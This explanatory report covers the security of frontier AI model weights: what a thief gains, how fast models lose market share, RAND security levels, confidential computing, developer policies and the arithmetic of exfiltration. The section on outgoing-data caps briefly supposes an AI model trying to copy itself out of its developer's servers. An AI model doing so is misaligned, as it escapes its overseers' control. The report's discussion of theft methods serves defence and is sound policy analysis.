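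Ord's argument works better for a thief who wants to compete commercially. Final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If they took the same share of Anthropic's in 2025, they cost about $410 million. Anthropic spent more than six times as much on inference that year, and a thief operating on the same scale would face a similar bill. Many thieves would need far less inference. A group looking for flaws in a few banks' software, for example, doesn't have to serve millions of customers. Running costs also fall over time. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

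Ord also considers developers using the extra inference during training, which would make stolen weights more valuable. A model might attempt a mathematics problem many times, and the developer would train the next model on the best solutions. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in a similar way. A search program used the network to explore thousands of possible continuations, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the result of the search directly. Repeating this made the network much better at choosing moves without searching. Someone who steals such a model gets the benefit of all that computing without paying for it.

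### A thief with chips of his own

For a state that already owns AI chips, R is the value of whatever else it would have run on them. Chips are widely available outside the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Not all of the rest belongs to likely thieves, and Fist and colleagues put the American advantage over China at about tenfold. China still has enough computing power to run a stolen model, though on a smaller scale than its American owner could.

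Training cost is a poor guide to what such a state would gain, because a government whose developers are months behind cannot buy an equivalent model today at any price. Until they catch up, T is effectively unlimited, and the gain is whatever the state can do with the model in the meantime. Fist and colleagues put the American lead over China at about eight months, and *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, puts it at seven to eight. On those estimates, a stolen frontier model would give China about eight months' use of abilities its own models would not yet have.

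How long the gain lasts depends partly on policy. Fist and colleagues believe that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could extend the American lead over China to more than two years. A theft would then gain China more time, so widening the lead also gives China more reason to steal the weights. Tighter chip controls would partly offset this, because with fewer chips China could make less use of what it stole.

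### How quickly a model loses its market

The commercial value of a model declines much faster. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found that the median frontier version on OpenRouter lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. They counted a version as frontier if it ranked in the top tenth for capability when it appeared. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can buy access to almost any major model and switch to another by changing one line of text. The researchers reconstructed weekly sales of 358 model versions between February 2024 and October 2026 from archived copies of OpenRouter's public rankings and, for the most recent weeks, its official data. They calculated each version's revenue by multiplying the number of tokens by the list price.

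To work out where the lost share went, Zhang and colleagues used a reference group of versions that were at least 26 weeks old and had not changed in price. They assumed that the appeal of these versions stayed constant, so a fall in the group's share meant that competing products had become more attractive, and the loss could be attributed to the products that gained. They found that frontier versions lost 2.56 log points of share to other products in the first year. Newer models from rival developers accounted for about four fifths of this loss, or about half if the reference group contains only versions at least a year old.

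A log point is a difference of one in the natural logarithm. A loss of 2.56 log points leaves e^(−2.56), or about 8%, of a version's starting share relative to the rest of the market. A version that began with 10% of the market would fall to about 0.8%, if nothing else changed. Zhang and colleagues also predicted the loss from how strongly buyers respond to capability and how fast rival models improve, and got 2.78 log points, which would leave about 6%.

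A model version's revenue falls less than its market share because the market is growing. OpenRouter's paid sales grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale after that year was earning only 8% less than at the start. But OpenRouter grew unusually fast. If the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

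These figures also imply a limit on how much revenue a theft can destroy. Zhang and colleagues compare a version's lifetime revenue with its annual rate of sales four weeks after launch. If the market grows no faster than OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, lifetime revenue equals only about 0.4 to 0.65 years of sales at that rate. A version selling at $1 billion a year four weeks after launch would therefore bring in $400 million to $650 million over its lifetime, before running costs. A thief who took every customer on the first day could not take more than that from the owner in sales of this version, although he might also take customers from its successors. By the time developers announce a version's retirement, typically eleven months after release, it has earned 88% of its lifetime revenue.

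OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who want to be able to switch models, and they probably switch faster than large companies, which buy elsewhere under negotiated contracts. Even on OpenRouter, the pace of switching depends on the use. A frontier version's share of programming work halves in about nine weeks, but its share of role-play takes about seven months to halve, and its share of translation showed no decline over the first year.

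### Why market share understates a thief's gain

An OpenRouter customer may abandon a good model for a slightly better one because both are for sale and switching is easy. A thief may not be able to switch, because the better model may be available only from a company that would close his account if it saw what he was doing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide the "shelf life" of a secret AI technique into the time before something better replaces it and the time before somebody else discovers it independently. For weights, OpenRouter's data measure the first period, which is months at most. A thief's gain depends more on how soon he could get an equally good model by other means.

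A stolen model's abilities don't decline. Zhang and colleagues point out that a system trained in 2024 answers a question today exactly as it did at release.

A stolen file may also give a thief assets that lose value more slowly than the model version itself. Developers carry data, methods and partly trained models forward from one version to the next, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the resulting lead shrinks by 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, or about 40% to 50%. A thief gets only some of these assets, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. The thief can also use the stolen model as a starting point for their own.

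### Harm that outlasts the lead

A commercial or military lead is relative, so it shrinks as rivals improve. But the harm someone can do with a model depends on how well the potential victims can defend themselves. If a stolen model can find a way into a hospital's network, the hospital remains vulnerable until somebody finds and fixes the flaw, even if ten better models are released in the meantime.

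Defences can improve quickly in computer security. Developers have given selected organisations early access to models that are good at hacking, so that these organisations can find and repair flaws before attackers have similar tools. Fist and colleagues think this could preserve the defenders' advantage. They are less hopeful about biology, because an attacker mainly needs information and practical skill, while defenders need factories, stockpiles, air filters and systems for detecting new diseases. A model that could help someone design a dangerous virus might remain dangerous for many years.

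A model that no longer sells can still be worth guarding because a stolen copy could do harm. Suppose a developer has retired a model but kept the weights, and a stolen copy would carry a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm before defences caught up. The expected damage from a theft is then $200 million. If better storage cuts the annual chance of theft from 5% to 1%, it prevents an expected $8 million of harm a year and is worth buying if it costs less than that. These figures are invented, and most of the harm would fall on people other than the developer.

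The argument for guarding a model's weights weakens once an equally capable model is free to download, because stealing them then adds little to what anyone can already do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models were only six to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. The main reason to guard an old model is therefore that it has abilities open-weight models lack, perhaps because the developers of those open-weight models filtered hazardous biology out of the training data.

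The scale of the harm is also uncertain. Fist and colleagues say the debate over whether AI helps novices make biological weapons remains heated, and that researchers had measured no significant effect as of mid-2025, although models have since improved on every biology benchmark. In computer security, Epoch AI and Ipsos polled American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share experiencing cyber incidents after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. But the polls covered people's everyday experience while Anthropic controlled the model, so they are weak evidence about what a criminal or an intelligence service could do with a stolen copy.

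### Models that can do AI research

Weights could be worth most when a model can do AI research, even if its developer never sells access to it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, describes a company close to fully automating its research as a primary case for that level of protection. It argues that at that stage a model's economic value comes increasingly from research inside the company and less from serving customers. Market data cannot capture this value because an unreleased model has no market share. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, also argues that the real danger to American interests is the theft of internal models, not of those already on sale.

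The estimate that a theft gains China about eight months assumes that the stolen model doesn't help the thief build better ones. An ordinary model gives the thief a one-time gain of today's best abilities, which newer models then surpass. A model that can do research could also help the thief build its successor, which could help build the one after that. Fist and colleagues therefore expect foreign adversaries to make stealing such weights a priority.

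Suppose a rival is eight months behind, and automation doubles the pace of the leader's research but not the rival's. The gap then grows each month by one month of progress at the old pace, reaching 20 months after a year. The rival may be able to stop the gap from growing if it steals the model that does the research and can use it as well as the leader does.

A thief is unlikely to use a stolen model for AI research as well as its developer could, because research also takes computing power. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research computing power for work other than final training runs, much of it experiments. A country with a tenth of America's computing power could run far fewer experiments, and the AI systems doing the research would need some of the same chips. Ord's point about running costs applies here too. Even for the leader, Fist and colleagues say, limited computing power or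 diminishing returns could mean that full automation merely sustains the present pace of progress.

There is good evidence that AI systems already do substantial parts of this work. Fist and colleagues cite measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles about every seven months. Anthropic's models now speed up AI training more than people do in the same amount of time. In another Anthropic experiment, models and two human researchers each spent five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for the humans. It is less clear whether models can judge which experiments are worth running, although Anthropic's tests on open-ended work show rapid improvement there too.

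As of August 2026, it was unclear whether this partial automation was speeding up AI progress overall. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that progress had sped up with its newest models, while Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration. OpenAI aims to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive said in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but they warn that the secure buildings and specialised chips this requires take years to plan.

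## What it costs to guard weights

Security takes money and staff time, reduces computing performance and slows research. The lower security levels mostly require money and staff time. At the higher levels, researchers also have to change how they work, and the developer may no longer be able to sell access to its best model. RAND warns that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next. The measures in the table are RAND's, and the last column is an interpretation of what developers have to spend or give up for each.

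| Level | Main additions | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Access controls and logs, multifactor login, regular updates | Licence fees and some staff time |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers, encrypted transfers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews | A security team on call at all hours, easy remote work |
| SL3 | Fewer people with access, restricted interfaces, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme | Researchers' freedom to handle weights directly |
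| SL4 | Isolated storage, confidential computing, hardware limits on output, vetting of investors | Computing performance, convenience, existing data centre designs |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, specially designed hardware, supervision of everyone inside | Years of preparation, and possibly public access to the model |

### From passwords to guarded copies

At SL1, a developer buys most of its protection, since modern devices and cloud services come with a good deal of security built in. RAND advises companies at this stage to use existing products because a home-made system is more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them. SL2 requires the developer to apply standard practice everywhere and to move every copy of the weights onto a limited number of monitored servers, because a copy on a badly protected machine would undermine the protection of the others. Thiergart (2025) mentioned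 in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops.

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 does, and from that level up the controls affect researchers' work. Researchers can use the weights only through a program that runs their job and returns the result. RAND wants this program to be simple and to contain as little outside code as possible, since each extra feature gives an attacker something else to exploit. Somebody has to write and maintain the program, and a researcher whose experiment it doesn't support has to wait until somebody extends it.

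Sensitive operations also need approval from more than one person. If a developer handles 50 such requests a day and a second employee spends 15 minutes checking each one, the checks take 12.5 hours of staff time a day, plus the time the first employee spends waiting.

Other SL3 measures are ongoing expenses. Guards search the premises for intruders and hidden devices, an elite outside team with access to the designs and code tries to break in, and the company checks its suppliers, including the air-conditioning provider. The company also needs two independent layers of security, so that a single failure doesn't expose the weights. RAND raises this to four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5. A developer can't save money by doing only some of this well, because heavy spending against hackers doesn't make up for a weak defence against burglars or bribery.

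### Where security starts to disrupt the work

Attackers at SL4 may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found, so RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and the developer may have to rebuild parts of its data centres. Employees use machines with as few functions as a Chromebook and leave their phones outside. The developer occasionally tests its staff's integrity and gives the security team authority to refuse compromises other departments ask for.

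RAND expects all this to sacrifice significantly more productivity, convenience and efficiency than the lower levels do. Of the SL4 and SL5 measures, its experts disagreed most about those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture, and their estimates of both benefits and costs varied widely.

Responding to a suspected break-in is expensive too. According to FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, the value of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending a little under $110 million a day on computing and infrastructure, so taking a tenth of its capacity offline for a day to look for an intruder would waste about $11 million. A developer that expects many false alarms will be tempted to leave the machines running.

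### Protecting weights while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage, but a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while they are in use. On recent NVIDIA systems, the hardware encrypts traffic between the main processor and the AI chip (GPU) and stops the cloud operator's software from reading the memory of either.

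*CloakLM* puts the resulting delay at roughly 10–20%, citing two earlier benchmark studies, one of NVIDIA's H100 and one of ordinary processors and GPUs. If Anthropic had used confidential computing for all of its $2.7 billion of inference in 2025, and the delay had required a proportional amount of extra hardware, that hardware would have cost $270 million to $540 million. The true cost could be much lower, because a slower answer doesn't always reduce the number of customers a chip can serve. But even a tenth of the lower figure, $27 million, would be more than half of the $43 million recommended in the Gordon–Loeb example for a developer with $1,000 million at stake.

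A developer could save money by using confidential computing for only some copies of the model, but a thief would then target the other copies.

Confidential computing also leaves gaps. The weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory because decrypting them at every step would be too slow. Someone who can physically probe the chip may therefore still be able to read them. The protected area covers at most a single rack of connected GPUs. Large models may need several racks, and the protection doesn't cover the ordinary network links between them.

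*CloakLM* describes a program designed to make a copy of the GPU's memory useless. Software for running models normally stores the weights in long, orderly blocks, so an attacker can work out where each layer begins and ends. The program loads the layers in random order, scatters their contents across the memory and keeps a map of their locations on the host computer. It also fills the connection between the host and the GPU with dummy traffic while the model loads, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

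The researchers tested it on NVIDIA L40S GPUs with three openly available models. Once a model was running, they measured no slowdown in its answers. The overhead came at startup and whenever the program reshuffled the memory.

| Model | Extra loading time | Time for one reshuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 9.1 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion weights | 16.1 seconds | 1.6 seconds on one GPU, 2.8 on two |
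| Qwen 3, 30 billion weights | 35.5 seconds | 3.0 seconds on two GPUs |

Frequent reshuffling slows the model down, but the slowdown was negligible when the program reshuffled at most once every 1,000 steps. A single shuffle at startup is enough against an attacker who copies the memory only once.

Without this protection, the researchers rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from copied memory in about eight hours, but with it they failed to rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. The protection increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes over the connection from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. In a simulated attack on the same connection, shuffling the layers reduced the accuracy of the stolen copy of a small classifier from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing between its two categories.

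These are good results for something that requires so little, but the test lasted only eight hours, while RAND's SL4 attackers have a year. *CloakLM* itself predicts that attackers will adapt. The largest model tested had only 30 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model may have. Above all, *CloakLM* assumes the host computer is secure. A hacker who takes over the host, or an employee who can read its memory map, can undo the shuffling. The program also doesn't protect models during training.

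In RAND's interviews, many experts independently recommended confidential computing as the next step, although it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024. By 2026 it still fell short of what the highest level requires. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor for part of their protection, and that commercial designs aren't built to resist physical attacks.

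### What developers have in place

In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a level on its own scale, not RAND's. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists approval by two people, control over changes to its systems, restrictions on software and limits on how much data can leave. The accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, reports more than 100 security controls. One of them, binary allowlisting, lets staff computers run only programs the company has approved.

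Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state, rather than at the intelligence services that define SL4 and SL5. It adopted them as a precaution, although it had not determined that Claude Opus 4 needed them. The company said its first attempt would almost certainly be imperfect and reserved the right to switch the measures off if they proved unnecessary.

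Anthropic's longer-term commitments have since changed. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks, specified the protection a model would need at each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required measures in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a third version, which separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do (Anthropic, 2026).

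RAND's SL4 now falls in the second category. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. For the first kind, Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the second, it promises "moonshot" projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and comprehensive logs of its AI development. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone, because a developer that stopped to meet them might fall behind less careful rivals.

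Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its earlier commitments. The change is at least evidence that the company expects SL4 to be expensive. Even its recommendation for the industry may be too weak for its stated purpose. Anthropic wants developers of models that can automate AI research to show that theft wouldn't help even top-tier states cause a catastrophe. But RAND defines SL4 as stopping only those states' routine operations, and such a model would probably be a top-priority target.

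Other developers had promised less by mid-2025. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which is not designed to stop criminal syndicates or insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI named no concrete security measures or benchmarks for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo was judging these companies by a scale he had helped design as first author of RAND's 2024 study.

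These documents record what companies have promised or say they have installed. It is much harder to find out how well the measures work. Thiergart, who works with developers on security, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, while some other developers were much further behind. She stressed that the estimate was her own and that no company had published its level.

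Surviving several realistic attacks would give a developer better evidence that its weights are secure than any list of controls can. At SL4, RAND wants developers to try to steal their own weights, both by hand and with automated tools. Nevo proposes that American intelligence and military agencies attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords.

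### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published the first draft of its standard a year later. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but according to the draft this does not imply endorsement. Thiergart and colleagues focus on the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

The task force's design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. Inside it, smaller "weight enclaves" contain the systems that handle the weights directly. Each enclave must fit within one building. Only tested and digitally signed programs can run there, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Anything larger has to travel on encrypted drives under physical guard. These restrictions could make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. The task force speculates that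 some kinds of training could get round this by physically moving drives once a day to exchange updates.

The buildings would follow many of the rules for rooms where American officials handle secret intelligence. They generally have no windows, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Staff cannot bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Because spies can reconstruct information from a computer's electromagnetic signals, the racks around the most sensitive machines must weaken those signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power.

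Two people with the highest clearance must be present whenever anyone is inside. Keeping a pair on duty around the clock takes more than eight full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. The company would also sort all its staff into five sensitivity levels and check them again every 13 to 18 months. People at the upper levels would have to report foreign contacts and travel, and the most trusted would also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough and think governments may have to help.

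The chips may take the longest to obtain. They would have to protect their own memory even when an attacker controls the host computer, encrypt the data they exchange with each other, and detect physical tampering. Chip makers must design in these features before manufacturing begins, so a developer needs to request them years in advance. The task force doesn't know whether suitable chips will be available in time.

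A developer that keeps a model at SL5 could lose the sales from it. The public cannot reach any system on an SL5 network, so a model inside it can do research for the company but cannot answer customers over the internet. RAND said in 2024 that serving customers at SL5 would need more research. A developer could still sell less sensitive models from outside the network, but holding back its best one for even a few months would be expensive because frontier models lose their market so quickly. SL5 therefore suits a model that is worth more to the company for internal research than for sale.

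The task force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. For now, it isn't asking them to work under SL5's rules. Nevo supports the same approach, because building the tools doesn't by itself slow down research.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer will have a model that needs SL5, and that reaching SL5 would take three years without preparation or six months with it. If the chance of theft in the meantime is 10% a year, preparing reduces the total risk from about 27% to 5%. At $100 billion of damage per theft, that reduction would be worth about $22 billion if the developer does have such a model. Because the chance of that is only 30%, preparing would be worth up to about $6.6 billion. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that SL5 works perfectly once in place.

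### The price of a secure data centre

Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate the cost of their standard. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would require tens of billions of dollars. He wants the American government to own them and run them through partnerships with companies, as it does its national laboratories. He would first study whether existing buildings are suitable, then build small pilot sites that can run models but not train large ones. In an emergency, a pilot site could also secure a model that turned out to be dangerous only after training.

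Nevo doesn't break the figure down or separate the cost of security from the cost of an ordinary AI data centre. The country would need many of the same chips and much of the same power supply anyway, so the extra cost of SL5 should be lower than the total.

Even part of that total would be hard to justify by lost sales alone. Suppose that security accounts for $20 billion and the facility lasts ten years, which comes to $2 billion a year before interest and running costs. If security reduces the annual chance of theft by ten percentage points, the spending breaks even when a theft would cause $20 billion of damage. Lost sales would rarely reach that figure, because a model version sells well for only a short time. The theft would usually also have to do serious harm to the public, or make the developer or its country lose a lead in AI research.

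### Slower research

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written in early 2025, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that the main drawback of security is lost time. A company has to hire staff and buy equipment, but it loses more when fewer employees can work with the weights and colleagues can't freely discuss a problem. If a measure slowed research by, say, 50%, or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a competitor, no company could accept it. Brundage thinks most individual measures have a much smaller effect, though adopting all of them at once would be quite disruptive.

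Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who think that stopping the most capable states from stealing weights is either impossible or not worth the delay. He disagrees with them but takes their argument seriously. If every employee at a leading American AI company needed a government security clearance, the company would lose many of the foreign researchers it depends on. Brundage calls the cost of some extreme measures "potentially infinite", because they could destroy the lead they are supposed to protect. Thiergart also thinks that clearances take too long, and that separating information as strictly as secret government programmes often do would reduce productivity too much. She doubts that leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. To avoid this problem, the SL5 Standard allows secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, with encrypted links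 to the main site.

A rough comparison shows how large a research slowdown better security can justify. Suppose a theft would erase the American lead over China, about eight months, and better security reduces the annual chance of theft from 30% to 10%. That saves an expected 1.6 months of lead a year. If the same measures slow American research by 13%, they lose about as much lead as they save. A 50% slowdown loses six months a year, which would be worthwhile only if security reduced the annual chance of theft by at least 75 percentage points. The comparison leaves out harm from thieves other than China, which would justify a larger slowdown, and the benefits that slower research would delay, which would justify a smaller one.

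The size of the real slowdown is therefore crucial, but none of these authors has measured it. Brundage and Thiergart rely on their experience of AI companies, and neither the SL5 Standard nor Nevo's proposal contains any data. For now, claims that strong security is tolerable or ruinous are mostly guesswork. Developers could gather data by recording how long researchers wait for access or approval, and by comparing how many experiments a team completes before and after a new rule takes effect.

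Some measures even save time. Brundage gives the example of single sign-on, which lets employees use many services with one login and is safer and more convenient than separate passwords.

### Protecting weights and little else

Brundage responds to the doomers by proposing that AI companies protect less. He thinks guarding every idea in a company would be too costly, whereas weights are large and few people need to handle them directly. A developer could therefore keep the weights in something like a vault, with well-understood channels for questions and answers, and require several people to approve any transfer. It could apply the strictest rules only to its most sensitive models. Brundage wants to make stealing a model much more expensive than building another one.

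He argues that an asset can be both useful and secure, and compares weights to the private keys that protect internet traffic. Some of these keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet companies routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them every day. But a key is small enough to stay inside a single tamper-resistant device, whereas a frontier model has to run on many powerful chips at once. RAND recommends developing a similar device for AI models, but it has not been invented yet.

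Some researchers need to work closely with the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would keep training, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) inside the enclaves, and would ban interactive programming there. Interpretability researchers often try something, look at the result and immediately try something else. Under these rules, each new program would first have to be tested and signed, which would delay some of the people trying to make models safer. Other experiments, including those that AI models write and run themselves, could take place outside the enclaves under looser rules.

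Brundage also wants companies and governments to share the development costs. He gives priority to confidential computing, which in early 2025 did not yet work at the scale of the largest models, and suggests public research money, tax credits for chip makers and thorough testing. He also proposes free, well-documented designs for systems that let employees use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. Once one group has paid for such a design, others can adapt it for much less. Nevo suggests that the American government could license some of its tamper-resistance technology, which it has kept partly secret. Sharing would reduce running costs less, because each developer would still have to pay for its own guards, extra chips and lost research time.

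Guarding only the weights leaves a company's research methods exposed. Brundage accepts this because a rival still needs computing power to turn a stolen method into a model. Thiergart is more worried, since a few lines of stolen code could speed up a rival's research. The SL5 Standard covers research secrets as well as weights. Under the standard, a developer concerned only about theft of its weights and encryption keys would follow a different set of government construction rules than a developer that also wants to prevent sabotage and the theft of research.

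## How enforcement changes as theft and copying become cheaper

Developers set their security budgets while the cost of theft keeps changing. If the cost of stealing a model fell by three-quarters, its developer might spend more on guarding it, or might decide that guarding it was hopeless and stop. A small extension of Allen's model of the thief and the valuable asset shows when each would happen. The extension does not come from Allen's article, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

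### A thief whose costs fall

In Allen's version, the owner can only choose how valuable to make the asset. Suppose instead that the asset is worth v and that the owner can buy protection. The thief chooses his chance of success, e, and pays ke²/2 for it, where k measures how hard the theft is. Each extra bit of success costs him ke, so he stops when that equals v:

e = v/k

The owner buys z units of protection at a price of m each, and protection makes the theft harder:

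k = a(1 + z)

where a is the difficulty of stealing the asset when nobody protects it. The owner chooses z to maximise

v − v²/(a(1 + z)) − mz

The middle term is the expected loss, v × e. One more unit of protection reduces it by v²/(a(1 + z)²), and the owner keeps buying until this saving equals the price m. That happens when 1 + z = v/√(am), which gives

spending on protection = v√(m/a) − m

expected loss = v√(m/a)

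The chance of theft is therefore √(m/a). In the table, v is 1, m is 0.02, and theft gets steadily easier from row to row. In every row, a thief would be certain to succeed against an unprotected asset.

| Difficulty of theft (a) | Spending on protection | Expected loss | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 0.125 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
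| 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.07 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As theft becomes cheaper, the owner spends more on enforcement up to a point, and then spends nothing. When a falls from 0.5 to 0.125, the owner spends about twice as much and still loses the asset twice as often, so a rising security budget does not show that the asset is getting safer. Below about 0.077, protection and the remaining thefts would together cost more than the asset is worth, so the owner stops protecting it, and spending drops from almost half of the asset's value to nothing.

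The chance of theft depends only on the ratio of m to a. If protection also becomes four times cheaper, m falls to 0.005 while a falls to 0.125. The chance of theft then stays at 20%, and the owner keeps about 0.6, almost as much as before. So a developer needs to know whether the cost of theft is falling faster than the cost of protection.

Cheaper copying of other kinds has the opposite effect. A thief gains no more from stolen weights than he would have paid for an equivalent model, so he tries less hard as equivalents get cheaper. If the weights are worth only w to him, the chance of theft becomes √(wm/(va)). Dividing w by four has the same effect on the owner's budget as making the theft four times harder. But cheap substitutes also reduce what the owner can earn.

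This version, like Allen's original, assumes that the thief takes the asset away. Suppose instead that a developer keeps half of the value of its weights after a theft. With a at 0.125, it would keep 0.45 of the weights' full value if it bought the best amount of protection and 0.50 if it bought none. It would stop buying protection once a fell below about 0.148, when theft was still nearly twice as hard as at the earlier threshold. A developer that can survive a theft commercially will abandon protection sooner, even if the stolen copy could greatly harm other people.

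The results also depend on assuming that there is one thief, who can see how much protection the owner has bought. He has no fixed costs, so he always makes some attempt, whereas the attacker in Ebel and Mitra's model gives up when his chances are poor enough. Protection makes all his effort harder by the same proportion. In reality, a developer faces thieves with very different abilities and may give up on stopping some but not others. The figure of 0.077 has no equivalent in dollars, and nobody has estimated a or m for a real developer.

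### What the thief of a large file has to pay for

To steal model weights, an outsider has to break into a system that holds the file, move the file out and avoid detection until the transfer is finished. Lowering the cost of breaking in makes only the first step easier. That is enough for most data theft, because a customer list or a set of passwords can be copied out in seconds, but a weights file of several terabytes takes longer.

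Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, set out the arithmetic for an intruder who has to send the file over the network. In simplified form, the number of days he needs is

T = file size / amount that can leave undetected per day

If the defender has the same chance p of noticing him each day, his chance of escaping detection for all T days is

(1 − p)^T

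| Days needed | p = 0.1% a day | p = 1% a day | p = 5% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 200 | 82% | 13% | below 0.01% |

Slowing a theft down helps most when defenders are likely to detect the intruder. If the chance of detection is 0.1% a day, an intruder has an even chance of remaining undetected for nearly two years, and an 82% chance of remaining undetected through a 200-day delay. That rate may be realistic for the most capable attackers, whose intrusions often last for years. If the chance is 1% a day, the same delay would stop most attempts.

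The formula treats p as constant, although a thief who moves more data per day is probably easier to notice. It also counts a theft as failed if the defender notices before the whole file has left, because Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. It doesn't cover an employee who carries the weights out on a drive. Their main finding is that a thief may be able to make the file much smaller than its developer expects, so the developer should not rely on the full file size when calculating T.

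The speed of a theft also determines what the defender can do about it. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) distinguish three cases in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A fast theft is over before anyone can intervene, perhaps because the intruder controls thousands of servers and each leaks a small part of the weights. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives a security team time to find and stop it. A slow theft takes months or years, and by the end the model may no longer be worth having.

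### Caps on outgoing data

Egress limits can prevent rapid theft of model weights. Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) proposes capping the total data leaving a developer's servers so tightly that even an intruder with complete control of those servers could not get the weights out. If a connection can carry only 100 gigabytes a day, even a highly skilled intruder cannot send 200 gigabytes over it in a day. A cap is also relatively simple to enforce, and it would restrict an AI model that tried to copy itself in the same way as a human intruder.

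The developer can't set the cap on outgoing data below what its customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI sends out about one terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about one terabyte. On those figures, a cap just large enough for customers would delay a thief by about one day.

These numbers are very rough. The estimate for OpenAI starts from the roughly one trillion tokens a day that the marketplace OpenRouter handled in November 2025, at two bytes per token. That comes to two terabytes, but the post gives 500 gigabytes. Correcting the error raises the final estimate for OpenAI from one terabyte a day to four. A reader who commented on the post suggested 1 to 10 terabytes of text a day for each data centre and 1 to 10 terabytes for the model. Across those ranges, the cap would delay a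 thief by anywhere from two and a half hours to ten days.

If a thief used the whole connection for a day, customers would notice that their answers had stopped. If he can use only a tenth of the traffic without being noticed, the theft takes ten days instead of one. But the developer has to leave some room for busy periods, and a cap at twice the normal traffic halves the time.

Commercial success weakens this defence. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenRouter was handling 164 trillion tokens a week by October 2026, about 23 times the November 2025 estimate. If a developer's own traffic grew that much while its weight file stayed the same size, the protection from a cap would shrink from a day to about an hour. Larger models and more data centres would offset some of this growth, but probably not all of it.

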